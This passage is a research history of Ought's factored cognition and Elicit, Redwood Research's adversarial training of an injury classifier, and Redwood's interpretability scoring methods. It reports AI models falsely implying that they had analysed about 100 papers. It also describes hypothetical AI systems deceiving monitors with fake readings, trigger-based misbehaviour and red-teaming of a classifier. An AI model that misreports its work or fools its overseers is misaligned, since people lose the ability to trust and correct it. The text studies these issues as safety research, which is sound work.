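The January 2020 results don't seem to have persuaded Ought that factored cognition was a bad idea. In 2022 Stuhlmüller was calling Elicit "our bet on the compositional approach", by which he meant building AI out of steps that people can follow. Ought also kept spending its engineers' time on decomposition, which suggests that this wasn't just an old slogan kept to please donors. Ought may have stopped experimenting because it expected the next experiment to be as hard to interpret as the last, even if it was still as confident in the idea. Stuhlmüller's answer supports this explanation.

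Language models were not good enough in 2019 to replace the human participants, so better models can't explain why the human experiments stopped. GPT-2 was failing most of Ought's trivia questions, and Byun remembered telling Stuhlmüller that he was wasting his time on a toy. Even in August 2022, Ought judged that models were barely good enough to stand in for crowd workers, which limited what it could learn from them. Stuhlmüller said in the Latent Space interview that Ought could have run the same experiments on later models if they had existed in 2017. The expectation of better models may have contributed to the decision to stop, since Stuhlmüller was already working with GPT-2, and it probably helps explain why Ought never went back to human participants.

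The founders talk most about wanting to build products. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that he had wanted to build tools for reasoning since before Ought existed. He tried a start-up after his time at Stanford, decided it was too early, and set up a nonprofit to do research until it was clearer how to get machines to reason. Byun had worked in financial technology and was looking for something of her own to build. She thinks research affects people only after someone else puts it into a product, so building the product was "a more direct path".

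By April 2024 Stuhlmüller and Byun were running a company and hiring engineers, so it suited them to say that the product had always been the goal. Ought's earlier statements support some of this account. In 2020 it argued that a widely used tool would be valuable in itself, and in 2022 it said that the team liked building things and got better feedback that way. A user who asked about Ergo was told that a small team had to focus on its core project. A team that small could hardly have kept up a long series of human experiments alongside Elicit.

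The best supported explanation for why Ought went on to build Elicit is that it preferred to work on products. Ought had that preference from the start, so it explains less well why the experiments ended when they did. The difficulty of interpreting the experiments explains the timing more convincingly. Neither reason gives others much cause to avoid factored cognition. An outsider who gave the idea a 50% chance before Ought changed course should have given it close to 50% afterward.

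### Supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the principle behind Elicit on 5 April 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. A process-based system works through steps that people understand and can check separately, whereas an outcome-based system learns from a score on its final result, and its makers may have no idea how it got there. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two.

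Four months later Ought described Elicit's design as based on supervising processes, "an implementation of factored cognition". It illustrated this with the question of whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. The question splits like this:

- Were the patients kept unaware of who got which treatment?
  - Did the trial use a placebo?
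    - Where in the paper is one mentioned?
    - Does a given paragraph confirm that the trial used one?
  - Could patients tell whether they were getting it?
- Were the researchers kept unaware too?

At the lowest level, a model gets one paragraph and one simple question. It might return a confidence level and the phrases it relied on. A user who doubts the final answer can trace it back to the paragraph where the error arose.

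Ought worried about training a large system as a single unit. If the only signal is whether people like the final output, training can't distinguish an aligned system from one that behaves well only while it is being scored. Ought proposed to avoid training the parts jointly, so that each could be a smaller model with a narrow job. A small model has less capacity for hidden knowledge or plans, and a narrow job makes it easier to collect feedback and search for failures. Ought called this "interpretability-by-construction", because engineers would build the system from pieces they already understood and have less need to work out afterwards what a trained network was doing. Ought still expected some joint training, but thought that reducing it would help.

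Yonatan Cale, who questioned Ought at length during the session, worried that the small models might be misaligned. He also wondered why, if limits and human feedback could make a small model safe, they wouldn't do the same for a large one. Ought pointed to the models' size and narrow tasks, which is a reasonable reply to both points. Cale also feared that harmless parts might together pursue a goal very effectively in a way users hadn't intended. Ought didn't address this as directly. Checking every step shows that each did its job, but somebody still has to decide whether those were the right jobs. In the film-review experiment, people who judged that kind of step missed the gap between the subclaims and the conclusion.

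Stuhlmüller tied the principle to factored cognition in a comment on a proposal to make AI systems reason in the open. He wanted the visible reasoning to be complete and to be the actual cause of the conclusion. A model that writes out its reasoning in one long passage may omit the consideration that decided its answer. When separate steps don't share the wider context, only what earlier steps pass on can influence a later one. Ought had placed the same restriction on its human participants, and by 2022 was using it to keep models' stated reasons accurate.

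Between 2019 and 2022, however, the problem became easier in one respect. The judges of film reviews had faced an expert who sometimes made the best possible case for a false claim. Medical researchers may exaggerate their findings in a paper, but they are not trying to defeat Elicit's questions. Elicit could therefore work well as factored cognition and still reveal little about whether factored evaluation can catch a capable AI system that tries to mislead its supervisors.

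Ought knew that product work could pull it away from research. It might learn nothing about alignment from building the feature most useful to customers, and the best solution to a product problem might be a bigger model. Ought also said it worried about applying "the decomposition hammer" where something simpler would do.

### Decomposition with language models

Ought first tried to give users a decomposition tool in early 2021, with a feature called composite tasks. GPT-3 proposed a set of research questions and then split each one into subquestions. Byun told Latent Space that the feature "didn't work and it was kind of overwhelming". Ought tried again in late 2022 with a general system for building research workflows, but hadn't narrowed the problem enough. The version that lasted began in 2023 and borrowed from computational notebooks, documents in which data scientists run an analysis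 one step at a time. The first two attempts were failures of product design more than tests of the theory, since a tree of subquestions can be a sound way to reach an answer and still be unpleasant to look at.

The individual steps were also not accurate enough. Stuhlmüller reported that, at one stage, training on good examples had reduced the rate at which the model misrepresented its sources to about 10%, which he called "obviously still unacceptable". At that rate, a table with one statement about each of 50 papers would contain about five misrepresentations. Errors also compound, so if each of five steps has an independent 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or about 59%. His proposed remedies included debate and splitting the checking into parts, so Ought now hoped to use factored evaluation to improve its own product.

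On 16 September 2022, Ought held an online "lab meeting" to present its progress on splitting reasoning tasks with language models, and invited other alignment groups to take up parts of the work. The main example was judging the strength of evidence in randomised controlled trials, including questions about placebos, and Ought compared the accuracy of its task-splitting method with baselines. It also showed the Interactive Composition Explorer, its free tool for chaining calls to a language model and inspecting each step's input and output.

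Such a comparison can show whether splitting a question helps a model answer it. The human experiments left open whether splitting an argument helps judges evaluate it, because Ought never gave judges the same argument both whole and in pieces. A test with models would have to do that, and include arguments designed by a capable opponent to deceive. This is much easier with models, because each step can go to a fresh copy that has no access to the other steps, and fatigue doesn't affect how it follows the instructions. The result would still be about model judges, while Debate and IDA both rely on human judgement at some point.

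When other researchers reported negative results on one- and two-turn debates, Stuhlmüller asked how much of this was due to "small-context supervision" itself and how much to incidental choices about how people interacted with the models. Wei Dai could have asked the same about the film reviews. Stuhlmüller later posted a study with a more encouraging title, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*. Success there would mean that a weaker model can judge stronger ones, as Debate requires, but a debate can succeed without dividing the judge's work among people or models who each see only part of it.

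After Wentworth criticised problem factorisation, Byun wrote as jungofthewon that people could go on forever finding real-world cases for and against it. She was more interested in how alignment researchers could update their beliefs from results at all, and asked what preregistration, fixing an analysis before seeing the data, would look like in their field. Ought had recommended preregistration for its own next experiment in its January 2020 report.

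As models improved, one of the original reasons for splitting tasks weakened. Early versions of Elicit had to cut a paper into chunks because the model could not take in the whole text. By 2024 it could, and Byun said the team had begun to move from breaking down the task to breaking down the evaluation. The software then had to find the passages that supported the model's answer so that a person could check them. Ought had made a similar move in March 2019, when its participants stopped producing answers and started judging them. Stuhlmüller still saw a practical advantage in small steps, because an engineer can find the step that broke when a long pipeline gives a bad answer. If a new model suddenly misses something in a long document, there may be nothing to inspect.

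Elicit's engineers did not apply the principle of supervising process rather than outcomes within every step. In early 2023 they trained a model to summarise abstracts by scoring its summaries against a written list of desirable qualities, such as being concise and containing only what was in the abstract, so they were supervising an outcome within that step.

By June 2026, when Stuhlmüller and Byun appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, AI models could do much longer research tasks by themselves. Stuhlmüller described a test from a few days earlier, in which his team asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had read. He said models apologised and admitted that they had not analysed 100. He blamed training that rewards a convincing report, because someone who read only the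 report would not have noticed. He called the test anecdotal, and he sells Elicit, but the test illustrates what checking a process can catch. On whether better checks on outputs could replace checks on the process, he said, "I actually think this question is still open."

### The spin-off

In August 2022 Ought had about ten staff. More than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and about 10,000 used it each month. Grants funded the service, and Ought experimented with asking users for donations. Stuhlmüller said at the time that Ought would probably find it harder to balance research against product work as a for-profit.

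About a year later, in September 2023, Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for its investors but also commits itself to a public purpose. Ought sold it the intellectual property, and most of the staff moved across. Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had no interests of their own in the new company, made the decision to sell as Ought's independent board. They first took advice from nonprofit lawyers and got an outside valuation. Ought kept a stake in Elicit, which raised $9 million from investors. The board reasoned that Elicit could raise more money and grow faster outside the nonprofit, and that the stake was a sensible investment for Ought. Byun later said that the change had made little difference to daily work because the team had already been releasing new features every week.

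Elicit now sells to researchers who need to apply the same procedure to thousands of documents, drugs or genes. Academics and other individuals are its largest group of users. Its customers also include seven of the 20 largest life-sciences companies, which use it for tasks from ranking possible drug targets to defending the price of a new drug. From spring 2025 the company rebuilt the product around AI agents. An agent writes a research plan in a small programming language that Elicit designed for this, and the software runs each step as written, so every item gets the same treatment. The company is also working on what it calls world models, which are explicit maps of what the evidence implies about causes and effects. A person or another AI system could inspect these maps.

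Ought still exists and accepts donations. When it announced the spin-off, its board expected minimal operations for the next few years and said Ought might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

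## Redwood Research's attempt to train a classifier that never fails

Whereas Ought had experimented on people, Redwood Research worked on language models from the start and hired people to attack them. In August 2021 it set out to build a system that could continue any story without describing an injury, even when someone tried to make it fail. The resulting system rarely failed on ordinary stories, but nearly all of that reliability came from the classifier's strict cut-off. The adversarial training that Redwood wanted to test made the system only about twice as hard to break.

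### Injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes

Paul Christiano proposed the project. Redwood needed a kind of failure that contractors could recognise without special training but that nobody could define in code. It chose injuries in stories, a choice that *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) described as arbitrary. An injury stood for something a powerful AI system must never do, such as feeding false data to the people monitoring it.

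Developers can't prevent such acts by checking everything the system does. They might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions once the system is in use. Random tests could also miss such acts, because a misaligned system might misbehave too rarely for testers to notice, or wait until it could tell the tests were over. Redwood hoped adversarial training would catch these failures.

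Early classifiers made obvious mistakes. In September 2021, one accepted a story in which the narrator runs across a room carrying a baby and drops it.

### How the system worked

The system had two parts, a generator and a classifier. The generator was GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which Redwood trained further on fan fiction. It took a prompt of three sentences from a story and proposed a fourth, called the completion. The classifier, about a ninth of the generator's size, read all four sentences and scored how likely the completion was to introduce an injury or make an existing one worse.

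Contractors labelled each training example, which consisted of a prompt and its completion, as injurious, non-injurious or "unsure". Redwood counted "unsure" as injurious to make the classifier cautious. The first training set had 166,210 examples. About 10% were injurious, because Redwood had picked stories in which injuries were likely.

The generator produced a completion and the classifier scored it. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the completion and drew another, up to 100 times. This method, called rejection sampling, let Redwood concentrate on the classifier without changing the generator.

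Redwood set its thresholds so that the system rejected a completion if the estimated chance of an injury was above about 0.2%, whereas a classifier would normally reject it above 50%. An extremely low threshold might have let through only dull or incoherent sentences, so Redwood measured how much filtering reduced quality. Contractors compared pairs of completions for the same prompt and chose the better one. If filtering did not reduce quality, they would prefer the filtered completion 50% of the time. Redwood chose the lowest threshold at which the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for this preference rate stayed above 48%.

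The attacks came in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand, looking for ones that described an injury but scored below 5%. Redwood then had GPT-3 paraphrase these and kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. In the last round, contractors produced 4,904 more examples using software tools that sped up the search. After each round, contractors labelled the new examples and Redwood retrained the classifier on everything it had collected.

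The contractors could write any completion they liked, including sentences the generator would almost never propose, partly because this was easier to organise. Redwood also argued that a future AI system might try to get past the filter on purpose, so a weakness mattered even if GPT-Neo was unlikely to trigger it. But the resulting attacks looked quite unlike ordinary stories, so training on them might do little to prevent ordinary failures.

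For the final comparison, Redwood trained one classifier on ordinary examples only and three others on a mix of ordinary examples and attacks from one, two or all three rounds. Each attack replaced an ordinary example, so all four training sets contained 166,210 examples. Attacks made up about 11% of the set that included all three rounds.

### What the threshold achieved

Redwood tested the four classifiers on 100,033 new examples, this time chosen without favouring violent stories. Contractors judged 2,447 of them injurious, or about 2.4%. Without a filter, the generator would describe an injury about that often.

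| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate after filtering (95% interval) | Quality (50% = no loss) | Harmless completions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 49.3% | 25.5% |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) | 49.6% | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) | 49.2% | 27.8% |
| Plus attacks made with tools | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) | 49.4% | 24.5% |

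The failure rate in the table is the chance that a reader who supplies a random prompt gets an injury back. Redwood could not work this out just by counting the misses among the accepted examples. Suppose the classifier accepts only one in ten completions of a very violent prompt. In use, the system would keep drawing until it had an answer, so that prompt would produce an output as often as any other. In a simple count of accepted examples, however, prompts like it would appear only a tenth as often as they should. Redwood corrected for this by giving each accepted example a weight of 1/p(x), where p(x) is the share of 100 fresh completions of the prompt x that the classifier accepted:

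failure rate = total weight of accepted injurious examples ÷ total weight of all accepted examples

Without a filter, about one completion in 41 would have contained an injury. Before any adversarial training, an ordinary classifier with a strict threshold reduced that rate about 800-fold, to about one in 33,000 (0.003%).

Strict thresholds did little harm to the quality of the completions because a story can continue in many ways. The system discarded 50–60% of the completions it drew, but only 3 to 13 of 5,000 test prompts, depending on the classifier, had no acceptable completion after 100 attempts. Ziegler and his co-authors did not claim that such strict thresholds would work as well on other open-ended tasks. If a question has only one correct answer, for example, a system that rejects it can't replace it with another that is just as good.

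The 0.003% estimate is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on two missed injuries with a combined weight of about three, and weights ranged from 1 to 100. One more miss with a weight of 50 would have raised the estimate to about 0.05%. Ziegler and colleagues warned that, for this reason, the true uncertainty was probably greater than their intervals showed.

The four classifiers had four different misses between them, and the researchers considered only one clearly injurious, a remark revealing that a new character had died. In another, someone tells a man that he didn't look so good the last time they met, but he may just have been drunk.

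Redwood reported the fall from 2.4% to 0.003% in the abstract of the paper's first version. In the final version, for the NeurIPS conference later in 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues left these figures out of the abstract and main text. They reported the raw counts of misses instead, and put the most emphasis on how long contractors took to find a failure.

### What adversarial training added

On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no visible difference. The classifier with none of it and the classifier with all of it each missed two injuries. These counts are too small to prove much, since halving the true failure rate would remove only one miss on average. Looser thresholds give better evidence, because every classifier then misses more injuries and a real difference should be easier to see. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, posting as dmz, told a reader that the classifiers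 didn't differ much at those thresholds either.

The contractors' search times showed a clearer effect. Redwood measured the average time to find an injurious example that the classifier accepted:

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With tools | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

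The ranges are 95% intervals. Training roughly doubled the search time in both rows, but the tools offset most of the gain. A contractor with tools needed 26 minutes to find a failure in the final classifier, not much longer than a contractor without tools had needed with the original.

In the first version of the paper, Redwood reported that the tools made finding failures ten times faster. That figure came from an informal trial with a single contractor, who found one failure every 20 minutes with the tools and only one in three and a half hours without them. A fuller comparison in the final version showed a speed-up of between one and a half and two times.

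Two other results suggest that retraining fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones. Attacks designed for the earlier classifiers often failed against the last one, while attacks designed for the last one worked almost as well on the earlier ones.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten examples per classifier for how bad the injury was and how plainly the text described it, without knowing which classifier each example had fooled. The worst example that fooled the original classifier mentioned the loss of a character's hand, while the worst that fooled the final classifier implied that someone's father had died in the past. But these ratings were one person's opinion of a small sample, and they depended on what the contractors had chosen to look for.

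### The announcement and the correction

When Redwood announced its results in May 2022, it described them as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive AI systems. It also reported the weaker findings, that search times had only doubled and that adversarial training had not improved performance on ordinary stories. But it presented the project as a success, and some of its comparisons were flattering. For example, it calculated that finding a failure by labelling random examples would have cost about $10,000, compared with about $8 for a contractor using the new tools.

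A reader pointed out that the fair comparison was with a contractor looking for failures without the tools. Ziegler agreed. By the time he replied, Redwood had made that comparison and found that the tools made the search about twice as fast, rather than a thousand times as fast.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a more basic objection. He had hoped for methods that would make failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, but Redwood had only doubled the search time, and the first doubling was probably the easiest. Even on the generous assumption that each further round of training doubled the time again, a contractor with tools could still find a failure in about 11 weeks of full-time work after ten more rounds, which would be a useful obstacle but far from a system that never fails.

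dmz replied that he had been hoping for more too. He thought Redwood had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that about 4,900 examples from the last round were not many for a classifier of this size to learn from. He still considered the classifier robust by the standards of machine learning, and guessed that a person without tools would need at least several hours to find a "crisp" failure. Nobody had tried this on the final classifier.

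Four months later Redwood published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, in which Ziegler said that the tone of the announcement had been too positive and that Redwood regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood also added a notice to the original post. Much of the evidence was the same as in May, but Redwood now judged it against the original aim. Adversarial training had neither reduced failures on random inputs nor eliminated the worst failures.

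The second point rested on a failure found after the paper came out. Nate Thomas, one of Redwood's leaders, used the tools to look for the most blatant failure he could find. In about 40 minutes he had a story in which a couple are quietly enjoying a garden, and then the man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored this at 0.10%, low enough for the filter to accept it. Thomas had written the completion himself, so the generator might never have produced it, but the project's rules had always allowed completions written by people. The example also undermines the earlier impression that the remaining failures were mild. The contractors may have found mild ones because they weren't looking for anything worse.

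Ziegler did not think Redwood had shown that adversarial training doesn't work, because mistakes in how it had run the training could explain the failure.

### What Redwood would have done differently

Redwood's follow-up experiments suggested that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. Redwood had kept some examples from the last round out of the training data. The classifier scored more than 99% of them below 50%, even though contractors had judged most examples of this kind injurious. Ziegler thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 attacks.

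This is compatible with the longer search times, because the threshold was so low. If training raises an example's score from 0.1% to 1%, the classifier still rates it as almost certainly harmless, but the filter now rejects it. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came this way. The classifier might have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks and give them higher scores, without getting better at recognising injuries.

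Ziegler traced part of the problem to the contractors' instructions. They had to get the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical example, a character's remark hints that someone else cut a throat the day before. Redwood never trained the classifier on anything as blatant as the exploding eyes, and he was not surprised that it missed them. He would have rewarded contractors for finding the worst failures they could.

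He would also have retrained the model far more often. Redwood updated it only once while collecting attacks with the final tools, so contractors could keep reusing any trick that worked. With many small rounds of retraining, the model might have learned to resist each trick, forcing contractors to find another. Eventually, only attacks that looked like ordinary stories would have worked, and training on those might have reduced ordinary failures too.

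Ziegler's most serious criticism was of the task itself, because the classifier could fail simply by misunderstanding a sentence, even if its training had otherwise gone well. A larger model would have understood more and scored better, but that would have taught Redwood little about alignment. The catastrophes that worried Redwood most take skill to cause. For example, an AI system has to be very capable to hack its own data centre and show its operators fake readings, but it can avoid that catastrophe simply by not doing those things.

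He suggested two changes to make the task more like that. Redwood could have counted only vividly described injuries as failures, and it could have trained the generator to avoid them. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it couldn't write a vivid injury. A generator that did fail would have to have learned something about how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn to avoid them. Redwood had originally planned to train a generator, but by May 2022 it had decided that this stage was not very important.

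Ziegler presented these explanations as informed speculation. Mistakes are easy to list after a project has disappointed, and a list like this could excuse almost any method's failure. The data do support some of his points, since the contractors' examples were visibly borderline and the classifier plainly hadn't learned to recognise them. Whether more frequent retraining or a better task would have rescued the project is a guess that only another attempt could have tested.

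Even so, Ziegler was right to call the result inconclusive. An inexperienced team using a small model and a few thousand attacks would probably have fallen short of near-perfect reliability even if adversarial training were a sound approach. He concluded only that nobody should expect to achieve robustness on a hard task "easily", by which he meant while making a lot of mistakes.

### Readers' responses

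Some readers thought Redwood was now being too hard on itself. Nathan Helm-Burger commented that a task hasn't necessarily failed just because it is unfinished. He had always assumed that the classifier was a step towards a generator that wouldn't produce violent scenes, and he still thought the generator was worth building.

Quintin Pope tried the garden story on GPT-3. The model answered wrongly when he asked directly whether the story contained violence, but reliably answered correctly when he told it to go through the text step by step. Thomas responded that a different model's success was unsurprising, because he had built the example to fool Redwood's classifier. He cared about how easily somebody could find a failure in a given model by attacking that model. Pope replied that GPT-3 had made the same mistake until it worked step by step, which suggests that the example exploited a weakness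 the two models shared. He agreed that the proper test would be to attack a classifier that reasons this way, and noted that Redwood's tools would be hard to adapt to one.

This exchange bears on how far the project's results apply to later systems. Redwood had expected larger models to do better but to be in "qualitatively the same situation", since the best models of the time still failed to understand many things that people understand. Pope's test supports the first expectation but provides little evidence about the second, because nobody in the discussion had spent time attacking the better classifier.

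In a later review of the post, Habryka called the project reasonable and praised Redwood for admitting that it had overstated its results. As far as he could tell, Redwood had not made a similar mistake since.

### Shlegeris's account

Buck Shlegeris discussed the project on Redwood's podcast, published in January 2026. He had not been closely involved in presenting the paper and said he didn't remember the details perfectly. He recalled that a number of people "yelled at" Redwood about the first version, and that the most helpful of them was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Ziegler had thanked Karnofsky for feedback on the September post, which fits this account. Shlegeris blames the overstatement on the pressure Redwood felt to look strong while it was competing for staff.

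Shlegeris's main regret is the size of the project. A growing technical staff worked on it for about six months before the team shrank to four people. He wishes the team had assumed that its first machine learning paper would go badly and picked a one-month project, so that it could publish the result and learn from the whole process with little effort. He also thinks the team set too high a bar for publishing and was confused about some of the concepts involved. He and Greenblatt now think that Redwood made many errors of research judgement in its early years.

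These criticisms are about how Redwood ran the project. A one-month project would have taught the team how to do research sooner, but it could hardly have produced the nearly infallible system Redwood was aiming for. Shlegeris's account therefore supports Ziegler's view that execution was a large part of the problem, but it adds no evidence about whether adversarial training can achieve very high reliability.

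### When the work stopped

The injury project had ended by September 2022, but the research line continued. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview published on 21 August 2022, host Daniel Filan introduced Ziegler as the leader of Redwood's adversarial training team. In the September retrospective, Ziegler still called adversarial training one of the most promising routes to making AI safe where a single failure could be catastrophic.

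Rubi Hudson asked in the comments why Redwood was ending the project when it had so many ideas for improving it. Ziegler answered that the team expected to learn faster in simpler settings. Changing the task and training the generator would have meant starting from scratch anyway.

The new tasks still defined a catastrophe that the model must avoid on every input, but a computer could check for it, so Redwood no longer had to wait for contractors. The team wanted to know which automatic methods find failures in language models, how often the model needed to be retrained, and whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones.

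Redwood was also interested in simple forms of relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker only has to describe a situation where the model would fail, not construct an input that causes the failure. For example, a model might misbehave whenever it sees a valid Bitcoin transaction record long enough to show that the year is 2030. An attacker could know this and still be unable to forge the record. Ryan Greenblatt had worked on the theory of this method, without using a model, soon after arriving at Redwood around the end of 2021. He says on the podcast that the work "didn't go anywhere".

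Redwood does not seem to have announced that it was ending this research. According to Shlegeris, its staff shrank during 2023 to four full-time employees by the time it wrote its first paper on AI control. He said everyone who had worked on adversarial training had left, "basically because that project wasn't going super well". The research must therefore have ended between September 2022 and late 2023. Ziegler later joined Anthropic, where he worked on a team that stress-tests the company's alignment work.

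Disappointing results seem to have caused this change, at least partly. But after the injury classifier, Redwood only moved to an easier version of the problem. It dropped the line after that second attempt, about which it has said much less. Shlegeris mentioned the attempt only briefly and didn't say whether the method failed on the simpler tasks or the team merely made slow progress, so his remark gives outsiders little reason to think less of adversarial training.

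### Classifiers at AI companies

AI companies have since built classifiers that detect when a user has gotten a chatbot to ignore its safety training, or when the chatbot is answering a question it shouldn't. Shlegeris finds the resemblance to Redwood's first project almost bizarre, since Redwood began more than a year before ChatGPT, working with models that simply continued a text. Redwood had already gone through the cycle of paying people to fool a classifier and retraining it on what they found.

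The companies do not appear to have got the idea from Redwood. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez of Anthropic whether the paper had helped with constitutional classifiers, the company's best-known safeguard of this kind. Perez told him it had had little or no influence.

Greenblatt thought, though he wasn't sure, that Anthropic relied much more than Redwood had on attacks written by AI models, and that it used simpler tools. Anthropic's classifiers seemed to work well enough that nobody needed anything more elaborate. Shlegeris thought that tools like Redwood's might still have made Anthropic's contractors 10% or 20% faster. Greenblatt doubted that this would have mattered much, because employees' time was probably scarcer on the project than contractors' time. He joked that Redwood might have helped by accident, if Anthropic had hired the same contractors after they had practiced at Redwood.

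If Greenblatt is right, the later classifiers lend some support to Ziegler's belief that better models would make the problem easier. But they face an easier test than Redwood's did. As Shlegeris pointed out, Redwood gave its contractors tools for lowering a classifier's score, whereas companies don't give real attackers such tools. A company can also count a safeguard as a success if it stops most misuse with tolerable drawbacks, a much lower standard than Redwood's in 2021.

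## How Redwood measured its interpretability explanations

Redwood began working on mechanistic interpretability in late 2021, before finishing its work on the injury classifier. Over the next year, its researchers tried to explain how several small models performed simple tasks, and they developed a way to score their explanations. Some explanations that had looked convincing got low scores. The team then had to work out whether those explanations were poor, the scoring method was flawed, or such models couldn't be explained at all.

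### What Redwood wanted explanations for

Developers who look inside an AI system to see whether it is plotting need to understand what they find. Redwood feared that a powerful system's reasoning might have no explanation a person could follow. Much of Redwood's interest was therefore in explanations that only a computer would need to handle.

One possible use was relaxed adversarial training, where somebody has to judge whether the failure an attacker describes could really happen. Redwood hoped to make that judgment with an automatic test of claims about the model's internals. Another possible use involved a weak model that developers trust and a strong one that they don't. When both take the same action, a computer might search for an explanation of why they agree, and the structure of that explanation might show whether the strong model was being deceptive.

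Redwood developed some of these ideas with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment. Shlegeris and Greenblatt remember thinking at the time that ARC might have a good theoretical solution to alignment within months. By June 2022 Shlegeris was leading Redwood's interpretability research, according to the introduction to his Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Taking pleasure in being wrong* (2022).

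All these plans required a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. At the time, researchers mostly invented new checks for each study, and readers had to understand both the explanation and the model well enough to judge for themselves. Redwood didn't think this would work for bigger models or teams.

### The indirect object study

Redwood's best-known explanation is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper tries to explain how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, as most readers would. The team was looking for a circuit, the subset of a model's components responsible for some behaviour. Shlegeris, a co-author, had urged them to find the biggest circuit ever.

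GPT-2 small processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Each of the model's 12 layers contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. Across 100,000 sentences with random names, places and objects, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

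The researchers started at the model's output and worked backwards with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but took one head's contribution to some later component from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap between the logits shrank sharply, that connection had been carrying information the task needed. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads, whose main parts work like this:

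- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that this name has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Some of the other heads provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Others make the right answer less likely, perhaps because hedging reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. Still others, called backup name movers, start copying the name only when the researchers disable the ordinary name movers. Removing a component to see what it does can therefore change what other components do.

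Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit. It should perform the task about as well as the full model (faithfulness), include every component the model uses for the task (completeness), and include nothing irrelevant (minimality). To test faithfulness, they switched off every head outside the circuit by replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs) with an average over sentences with three different names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's average gap between the logits.

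At first the team averaged over sentences from the task itself, and switching off the heads that detect repetition seemed to make little difference. That average still contained the information that some name had been repeated, so replacing the heads' output with it did not really switch them off.

The final circuit did better on the tests than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest of them. It also left out the MLPs, whose role the researchers left for future work. The model could usually still do the task when they removed any one MLP other than the first, but not when they removed all the MLPs after the first together.

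The explanation made one useful prediction. If the circuit finds the indirect object by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. One author took about an hour to find sentences that had this effect, by adding a remark such as "David had a good day" before Elizabeth gives something to David. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. But it still preferred the right one in more than three quarters of cases, which the simple algorithm doesn't explain. A later forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, makes this objection, pointing out that the algorithm doesn't specify what to do when the indirect object is repeated.

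The team had also chosen this task partly because it looked easy to explain, so success with it was weak evidence that researchers could explain whatever behaviour they cared about.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) set out a more general test. An explanation of a model implies that many changes to the model's internal activations shouldn't affect its performance. Causal scrubbing makes as many of those changes as possible at once, then measures how much worse the model performs.

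Redwood used an example much like this one, in which a small imaginary model receives three numbers and has to answer yes if either of the first two is greater than 3.

1. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph. One node checks whether the first number is greater than 3, another does the same for the second number, and a third node combines their answers. The third number plays no role.
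2. The researcher matches each node to a part of the model. Suppose that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines them. Part C matches nothing, so the explanation treats it as unimportant.
3. A computer replaces the activations. If the original input is (5, 6, 7), A can receive its activation from (8, 0, 4), because both inputs start with a number greater than 3. It can't receive one from (2, 6, 7). C can receive its activation from any input at all.
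4. The computer measures the model's loss, which is a score for how badly its predictions match the right answers, and averages it over many random replacements.

The third step works backwards from the output and repeats at every node. By the time it reaches the input, A may be using the first number from one example and the other two from another. In Redwood's most detailed explanation of a real model, a single run combined pieces of up to 51 inputs. If the explanation is accurate, the mixture still contains everything the model needs, and the loss barely changes. If the explanation leaves out something important, the replacements destroy that information and the loss rises.

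Redwood swapped in real activations instead of zeros or averages because the explanation implies only that part C has no information relevant to this task, not that C is useless in general. Setting C to zero could disrupt later parts of the model that have never received a zero there, and averaging removes the variation they normally receive. An activation from another input is normal for C but unrelated to the right answer for the current input.

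To turn the loss into a score, Redwood compared it with the loss of the untouched model and with a baseline in which the relevant information was missing:

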